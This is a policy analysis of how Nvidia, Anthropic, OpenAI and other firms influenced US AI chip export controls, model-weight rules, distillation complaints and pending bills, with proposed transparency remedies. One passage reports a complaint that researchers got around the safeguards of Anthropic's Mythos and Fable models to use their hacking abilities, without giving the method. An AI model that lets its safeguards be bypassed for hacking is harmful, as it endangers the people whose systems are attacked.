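The other large developers have other businesses that give them competing interests. Google told the White House in March 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Google also has its own chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than OpenAI does. Microsoft wanted to end the rule's caps but keep its security standards, and later supported a proposal to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Meta and xAI have been less prominent in the argument over chips.

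The companies agree more about Chinese developers' use of their models. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute listed Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of copying their models' abilities.

### Why chip controls help these companies

A developer with fewer chips can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. If each H100 achieves 40 percent of its top speed, or about 400 trillion operations per second, 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to train a model with 10^26 operations, a size that appeared in BIS's rules. The nearly 580,000 H200s that Commerce approved for China have the same processor, so together they could train that model in about five days if a developer could link them all efficiently.

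Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for American models. In its favorable scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies", which would greatly benefit Anthropic's own business.

A longer lead over Chinese rivals is also worth more per customer. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. If that continues, the price of using a new American model's level of capability will have fallen to about a third of its starting level if a Chinese rival matches it after six months, and to about a thirtieth if the rival takes 18 months. Other American developers would still push prices down in the meantime.

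Export controls are one reason Chinese developers have less computing power. Kyle Chan, testifying at the same hearing, also cited weaker domestic chips and much less access to capital. American developers would therefore keep some advantage even without controls.

A person with no stake in Anthropic could find its security argument convincing. The company says China's military is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also says its own Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, and that China's government would have had such a system first if a Chinese company had built it. But officials can't easily treat Anthropic's advice as independent evidence, because its commercial and security interests support the same policy.

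### Nvidia's "tall tales"

Anthropic wrote in its April 2025 post that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied in a statement to CNBC that American companies should innovate rather than tell "tall tales", and that America couldn't win in AI by manipulating regulators.

Both stories came from real customs cases, but Nvidia had a point that they were poor evidence of large-scale smuggling. The fake baby bump held ordinary computer processors and phones. Nvidia did not have a point about the size of the problem, though. By 2026 Anthropic had a better example: federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

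In June 2025, Jensen Huang said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie on the Big Technology podcast. A year later, when critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business, Amodei wrote that protection from competition "has never been my goal".

Cases where security and profit conflict are better evidence of a company's motives than its denials. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2026 Anthropic also opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American developers, but argued that it would do nothing to stop China's military from using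 a secret model. These cases suggest that profit doesn't explain everything the company asks for.

### What officials did with the requests

| Request | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: keep the country tiers but end the caps (March 2025) | BIS dropped both in May 2025 |
| Anthropic: keep the tiers and tighten the limit on small orders (April 2025) | BIS dropped the rule two weeks later |
| Anthropic: don't sell H200s to China (January 2026) | Commerce approved nearly 580,000 |
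| Anthropic: close off foreign data centers (May 2026) | BIS required licenses above a threshold in November 2026 |
| Anthropic: act against copying of its models (2026) | The White House and security agencies issued warnings |

The November rule is the best candidate for one that Anthropic influenced, because it came six months after Anthropic's paper and addressed the same problem, rented computing power. But BIS had been worried about that problem since October 2023, and Congress already had a bill on it. The rule is also looser than Anthropic wanted, because it still allows some rentals. Anthropic probably benefits from the rule, but that doesn't show that Anthropic caused it.

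### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule brought developers' own products under the chip rules by adding an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

The entry covered closed-weight models (those whose weights aren't public) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would review license applications under a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A companion rule extended the control to certain models trained abroad. Exceptions would have covered many transfers to companies from the United States and close allies.

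Few startups could have reached the threshold. On the assumptions used above, training at 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $175 million, not counting failed runs, staff or data. So the control would have applied mainly to Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that models whose weights anyone could download were exempt from the control. Licensing exports of a file that was already public would have achieved little. But the exemption also let a developer avoid the control by publishing its best model, which would give China more than a leak to one foreign data center would. BIS was counting on companies not to give away such an expensive product.

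The exemption gave open-weight developers such as Meta an advantage over closed ones such as Anthropic. BIS would have found it very hard to control published weights, so the exemption doesn't look like a favor to Meta.

It isn't clear that any developer argued for the control on model weights. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited assessments by intelligence and homeland security officials to support the control. Anthropic supported the rule as a whole, but its three recommendations concerned chips and enforcement. OpenAI was lukewarm, writing that controls on model weights, "if any", should also promote the use of American models abroad.

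BIS never enforced the control and removed the entry on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The repeal removed a burden that large closed developers could have faced but never did.

### The letter that shut down Anthropic's models

The government restricted Anthropic much more severely. On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent the company a private "is informed" letter that required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners on short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

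The letter reportedly followed a complaint from another American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models' hacking abilities. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company or say whether it competes with Anthropic.

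The letter's legal basis was weak. BIS had long held that using software on someone else's server isn't an export, and the regulation cited in the letter covers military intelligence users in particular countries, not foreigners in general. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

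For 18 days, competitors could sell to customers who had lost access to Anthropic's models. Those competitors included Chinese open-weight developers, whose models Washington can't switch off. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), trade expert Chorzempa called the uncertainty over access "a big advantage to open models". If the complaint came from a rival developer, this would be a rare case in which private contact quickly hurt a competitor. But officials also had a real security concern, and Anthropic was itself one of the most established developers.

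### Training on a rival's outputs

The developers' newer demand concerns distillation, in which a company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so it partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American developers' work (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Just Security). In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had carried out the largest such operation that it knew of (Quartz, 2026).

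If each of the 16 million exchanges produced a 1,000-token answer, the answers would total 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.1 percent of the nearly 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and the answers were divided among three companies. They couldn't have replaced ordinary training, but they may still have been valuable, because a fairly small set of good worked examples can considerably improve a model's reasoning or programming.

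Officials took up the complaints. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing Chinese and other foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation. He warned that they could release products that seemed to perform comparably on some tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. In September, three U.S. security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a public advisory, The Next Web reported.

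Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters. Developers do routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and no American law specifically forbids distilling someone else's. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law doesn't clearly prohibit them.

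The stronger American complaint is about the fake accounts, because it is wrong for a company to lie about who it is to get around a ban, whatever it does with the answers. That objection doesn't apply to a customer who pays openly and then trains a model on the answers. OpenAI's position is also a little awkward, because it forbids others to learn from its models' writing but wants to learn from other people's writing without permission. Its March 2025 proposals asked the government to preserve AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted work.

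The importance of distillation is disputed too. One unnamed U.S. official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Amodei doesn't think it can put China ahead, but says it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones.

### Who gains and who loses

American startups have the most to fear from the campaign against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). Such terms apply to American customers too, so a startup in Ohio can't train a small, cheap competitor on Claude's answers without breaking its contract. If Congress made distillation illegal without distinguishing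 fraud from ordinary use, the government would help enforce that restriction. Anthropic also wants American developers to share information about suspected distillers. That could catch fraud, but a startup that one developer flagged by mistake might lose access to several developers' models.

Many American startups also use Chinese open-weight models, which cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, covered by The Record, recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Startups that sell to the government would have to switch to American open-weight models or pay for a closed model. Chip controls affect these startups more slowly, because Chinese developers with fewer chips will have weaker models to give away.

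American open-weight developers could gain, since Chinese companies are their main competitors. But they also worry that suspicion of Chinese models will lead to restrictions on all open weights. In July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's copy of the letter, argues that the United States needs a strong open ecosystem rather than one leading model. James's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign, and that no signer sells access to a closed frontier model of its own. The signers also have commercial interests. For example, free models leave customers more money to spend on chips.

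The effect on other foreign developers depends on where they are. A French company would have faced no caps under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's 2025 proposals. An Indian company would have done better under OpenAI's proposals, which offered India a way out of the middle group, than under Anthropic's, which would have made small purchases harder. Anthropic also praised the AI Diffusion Rule for ensuring that the AI buildout "happens in America by American firms". That argument would favor American companies even over those in friendly countries, which concern about smuggling doesn't explain.

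Chip controls hardly favor established American developers over new ones. A new company training its first large model in California gets the same protection from Chinese competition as Anthropic does, though Anthropic has far more sales to protect.

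## What has limited company influence?

Congress, rival officials, rival companies and foreign governments have limited what companies got from the chip controls. Beijing has probably cost Nvidia the most, by discouraging purchases that Washington had approved. Congress gave way to Nvidia in 2025 but is now close to taking some decisions away from the Commerce Department. Nobody designed these limits to protect newcomers, and some limits help other large companies.

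### Four bills in Congress

Lawmakers usually try to attach chip measures to the annual defense bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than 50 years. The final text of the latest bill, released on December 8, 2026, contains three such measures, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). One is the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) identifies the others as the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The table also includes two bills that took other paths.

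| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 9, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies satisfy American demand before exporting to China | Congress left it out of the defense bill in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and let Congress block other sales | In the defense bill, awaiting votes |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track exported chips | In the defense bill, awaiting votes |
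| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over remote use of chips | Passed the House in January 2026 and went to the Senate Banking Committee |

The GAIN AI Act would have required a company to certify that it had met American demand before it could get a license to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. The House's defense bill had no comparable provision, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, so the act was in a weak position from the start. Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove it from the final defense bill.

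At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia reported spending about $5 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025, including on other subjects, though trade associations may have spent more on the same cause.

Nvidia's victory was incomplete. In January 2026, BIS required H200 exporters to certify that American customers wouldn't face delays. Officials may or may not have taken the idea from the bill, but it is a milder version of the requirement Nvidia had fought, and BIS can relax it without asking Congress.

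**The AI OVERWATCH Act**, which Banks also leads, would limit what a president can offer. Nvidia can't currently sell Blackwell chips to China. The administration could change that, and Huang has said Nvidia would pay a 25 percent share on those chips. The act would rule out such a deal for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a license.

The 30-day window may not stop many sales. Congress has long had a similar power over arms exports and has never stopped a sale by overriding a president's veto. But lawmakers would at least hear about a sale in time to object. After Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked Commerce for a briefing by January 15, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry* (Roy, 2025). BIS's new policy took effect that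 day.

Nvidia and AMD compete for customers, but in September 2026 both pressed the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the provisions removed or softened, according to Politico reporting summarized in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Exporters would also have to report any diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

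The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a September letter asking congressional leaders to leave the tracking bill out of the defense package. The letter argued that even the impression of more government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. That is a real commercial risk, but Nvidia undercut the argument on November 30 by announcing that foreign cloud companies specializing in AI chips would have to use Nvidia's tracking software, which can support U.S. government audits.

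A tracking requirement could also help Nvidia against smaller designers. Nvidia already has the software, while a startup would have to build or buy a system for a few thousand chips. The inventory monitoring option might keep that cost down, depending on how Commerce writes the rule.

**The Remote Access Security Act** passed the House 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It would amend the 2018 export control law to let BIS require a license to use a controlled chip over the internet. Officials would first have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie explains. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024).

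FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill because controls on physical chips don't stop Chinese companies from renting them. It is hard to tell which companies lobbied against it because cloud companies have mostly left public opposition to their trade associations. The November 2026 rule covered rentals by a different legal route, the supply of chips to data centers. A later administration could repeal that rule on its own, whereas the defense bill would make Commerce require licenses for remote access.

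### Why Nvidia had less success in 2026

Criticism of Huang sped up the defense measures. Lawmakers questioned him about chip smuggling and his personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. U.S. officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang has denied sharing sensitive information.

But the bills were advancing before the scandal became public in November. The House committee voted in March, and the Senate added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its defense bill in July. Without the scandal, Nvidia and AMD might still have persuaded the White House to intervene at the end, as it had in 2025.

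Huang's access to the Senate Banking Committee shows how little private meetings can guarantee. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that he met the committee's Republican members privately in December 2025. Senator Mike Rounds called it "a very healthy discussion". Senator John Kennedy skipped the meeting, saying Huang wasn't an "objective, credible source" on sales to China. The committee's Democrats, who were shut out, wanted Huang to testify in public. He testified publicly a year later, just after the committee's Republican chair had approved the bills Nvidia had been fighting.

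The bills could still fail or change. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. He spoke before the final text came out, so the odds are probably better now. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign a defense bill that included them, because Trump wants the military funding.

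Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised bill would allow it with U.S. permission. The Dutch government and ASML both wanted a weaker bill, and it isn't clear which of them, if either, influenced the change.

### The dispute inside the cabinet

A company that persuades the Commerce Department may still lose if other departments oppose it. The Axios article *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes such a dispute over companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It relies on six high-level sources who heard the discussions or were briefed on them.

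According to these sources, Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5, 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler resisted pressure to carry it out. On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in the Situation Room about Commerce's failure to act, particularly against Megaspeed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer sided with Bessent.

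The group then went to the Oval Office. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", but Trump told them to go ahead. Outside, Lutnick said he would develop some options and come back. One source said nothing had happened when Axios published its article six days later.

A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The sources may have talked to reporters to pressure Lutnick, so their account of his behavior may be one-sided. But later events fit the claim that other officials took over. On November 19, BIS released the remote access rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. By the end of the month, Commerce had restricted seven Asian companies, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). A federal indictment now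 alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, The Business Times reports. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

None of this shows that Lutnick delayed because Nvidia asked him to. Fear of a trade war was reasonable, since China had already used its control of rare earths to win concessions. But if the sources are right, six months passed between Trump's first approval and his third. By delaying the paperwork, an official can give a company months of extra sales without changing the policy decision.

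Other companies still have influence when rival officials win. Before deciding on November 5, Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Trump may have wanted technical advice from someone he trusted, but Musk also had a stake in the outcome because he owns xAI, which competes with Chinese AI developers and buys large numbers of Nvidia chips.

### When Nvidia's customers opposed it

According to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia, their supplier, opposed the bill and called it unnecessary interference in the market. Meta and Google took no public position. Some officials doubted the bill was needed because the Commerce Department could already restrict chip exports.

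Supporters presented the GAIN AI Act as a way to help small buyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) argued that regular backlogs "push smaller U.S. buyers to the back of the queue". That may well be true, but a rule that puts American buyers ahead of Chinese buyers doesn't set the order among American buyers.

Suppose large cloud companies are waiting for 900,000 chips and startups are waiting for 10,000. If Nvidia redirects 100,000 chips from China and divides them in proportion to orders, the startups get about 1,100. They would get fewer if Nvidia filled its biggest orders first. Startups could still benefit, because cloud companies with more chips might charge less to rent them out.

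The bill's other main benefit more plainly favored large companies. Its backers supported a clause that would let "trusted entities" receive exports without licenses, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft could use this for data centers around the world. A startup with one American data center would gain nothing from it, and a young cloud company expanding abroad would first have to qualify as trusted.

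The effect on foreign companies depended on which sales the priority covered. Most accounts describe it as applying to sales to China and other embargoed countries, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported that supporters wanted American companies ahead of the rest of the world. Under that version, a French or Indian startup would also have had to wait behind American buyers such as Microsoft.

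Critics of the GAIN AI Act had reasonable objections that didn't depend on Nvidia's profits. CSIS objected that the bill would restrict older chips that posed no threat to national security. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that Congress should focus on clean energy for data centers and on attracting AI engineers. If electricity is the main constraint, American companies may not have enough of it to run the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China.

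The alliances shifted again in 2026. Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that industry groups lobbied hard against the new bills and that Anthropic was the notable exception among the major AI companies. OpenAI belongs to the trade association behind the September letter, but by late October it was reportedly backing a congressional effort to limit China's access to chips. Officials therefore can't assume that every member of an association agrees with its letters.

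Disagreements between large companies can stop one of them from controlling the debate, and they give officials a second source of information. This check is weak when the companies agree, as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle did about the country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule. Small chip designers have rarely had enough influence to counter Nvidia.

### Beijing's limit on Nvidia's sales

Nvidia persuaded Washington to approve H200 sales but couldn't make Beijing accept them. Commerce approved nearly 580,000 H200s, which would have brought in about $14.5 billion at $25,000 each. In the second quarter of 2026, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed chips, although in its latest quarter it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China.

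Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rises to about half. American controls account for part of this shift, but Beijing has also steered buyers toward Chinese suppliers. It seems to be managing purchases rather than banning them. In late September its industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation chips they planned to buy.

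Beijing therefore reduced what Nvidia earned from its influence without reducing that influence. China's reluctance to buy also gave Nvidia an argument for looser controls. In December 2025, on the day he discussed export controls with Trump, Huang told reporters that China wouldn't accept degraded chips, "so we should offer the most competitive chips we can". Five days later, Trump approved H200 exports to China. Beijing's policy has mainly benefited Huawei, which is also an established firm.

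Foreign pressure has also helped companies, as when the Dutch government defended ASML. A foreign government will oppose a company when their interests conflict, but it has no particular reason to care whether American rules are fair to startups.

### License reports and public data

Congress requires some disclosure of export license applications. The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which became law in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report each year to congressional committees on applications to supply certain companies on its restricted lists. The reports must include who applied, what they wanted to sell, who would receive it and what officials decided. Only the overall statistics are public.

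These reports could reveal favoritism toward particular suppliers of listed companies such as SMIC. But they would apparently omit most of the H200 licenses, because BIS's January policy doesn't allow sales to listed parties. House members learned about those licenses by using their separate power to get BIS's files. Congress could extend the annual report to every license for a 3A090 chip, which would include the H200 licenses.

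Published data would let outsiders check for a tilt toward established firms. BIS could report separately for large and small companies how many applications it approved, how long its decisions took and what kinds of conditions it imposed. Researchers could then run tests like those on the Section 301 tariff exemptions, although the small number of chip designers would limit what they could learn.

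Companies would object that totals can reveal confidential sales figures. If only Nvidia and AMD had applied in a quarter, AMD could subtract its own sales from the total and learn Nvidia's. Delaying publication by a year or more would make such figures much less useful to a competitor. AMD also told investors about its MI308 sales to China within months of making them, so this kind of information isn't always very sensitive.

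The standard license conditions would be more useful to a startup than the totals. If BIS published them, a new exporter wouldn't have to guess what Nvidia had negotiated. BIS could keep private the details that smugglers could exploit, such as a purchase size below which customers face fewer checks, and publish the rest.

### Records of meetings

BIS could also publish a log of its contacts with companies. Other parts of the government already do something similar. The White House office that reviews draft regulations lists its meetings with outsiders about those rules. In many pending matters, people who lobby the Federal Communications Commission must file a summary of the contact, usually within two business days.

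A log like this would have shown in early 2026 that Kessler was discussing H200 license conditions with Nvidia's general counsel. AMD or a startup could then have asked to comment on the same draft. The log wouldn't prove that Nvidia changed anything, but researchers could compare meeting dates with changes in the text.

Companies that need licenses seem unlikely to stop sharing technical information with officials because of the log, especially if it gives only the date, the people and the subject. The workload is a more practical problem, because Nvidia's general counsel reportedly spoke with officials several times a day. BIS could limit the log to conversations about draft rules, general license terms and investigations, and withhold entries about an investigation until the case is over.

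The largest gap in a Commerce log would be contact with the White House, such as Huang's phone calls with Trump. The public generally can't request presidential records until five years after an administration ends. Congress could ask for a summary of company contacts whenever the president approves a major sale, but a president might refuse on constitutional grounds.

### More engineers at BIS

Disclosure shows who talked to officials, while technical staff would make officials less dependent on what companies tell them. Before BIS published the rules, engineers who tested likely chip designs against a draft limit might have spotted the gaps that Nvidia later used for the A800 and H20.

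Twenty engineers at $300,000 each, including benefits and equipment, would cost $6 million a year. The government's 25 percent charge would raise that much from 960 H200s at $25,000 each. Microsoft, Anthropic and the House Select Committee on China have called for more resources for BIS, so this may be the easiest remedy to agree on.

BIS has difficulty hiring chip experts because Nvidia can pay an experienced designer much more than the government can. Someone who joins BIS from Nvidia may also plan to go back. BIS could borrow staff from the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Officials would then be better able to question what a company's chip designers tell them, though they would still need companies' expertise.

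### Comments before a rule takes effect

A comment period would let small and foreign companies see a rule while officials can still easily change it. For example, a startup that designs security camera chips could have asked for an exemption from the foundry presumption before it took effect.

The usual objection to advance notice is that if BIS announces it will restrict a chip in 60 days, Chinese companies will spend those 60 days buying it. That is a strong argument for tightening a rule without notice, but it doesn't apply to loosening one, because companies can't stockpile chips under a permission that hasn't taken effect.

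BIS could therefore publish drafts of exemptions and approved lists, and keep using interim rules for new restrictions. Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8, 2025, and the rule took effect 38 days later, which would have been enough time for a 30-day comment period. If BIS had published a draft of its July 2026 list for the UAE, competitors could have asked why it included eight American companies and no smaller ones.

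Comment periods alone won't equalize influence, because large companies can write longer and better comments. They work best if BIS has to answer the main points raised in the comments. For urgent restrictions, Congress could make an interim rule expire after a year unless BIS has responded to comments by then.

### Simpler routes for small firms

Some disadvantages for newcomers come from requirements that BIS could simplify without giving up its review. For example, the January policy caps the volume of a designer's exports to China based on its past American sales. BIS could let each designer apply to export up to 12 million TPP a year outside the cap, which would be 2,000 chips with a TPP of 6,000 each.

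Anthropic's objection to the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule also applies here, because smugglers could split a large purchase into several small ones. To counter this, BIS should keep the license and customer checks and add together all purchases by companies with the same ultimate parent. The startup would be exempt only from the volume cap. Front companies could still hide who owns them, so BIS would need enough investigators to check.

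A short standard application would also help newcomers, particularly if BIS published examples of acceptable customer screening. Large companies would benefit too, but they would save less because they already employ teams of lawyers. If BIS also had to decide small applications within a fixed time, it would need more staff. Otherwise it might meet the deadline by refusing anything that looked complicated, which would hurt newcomers.
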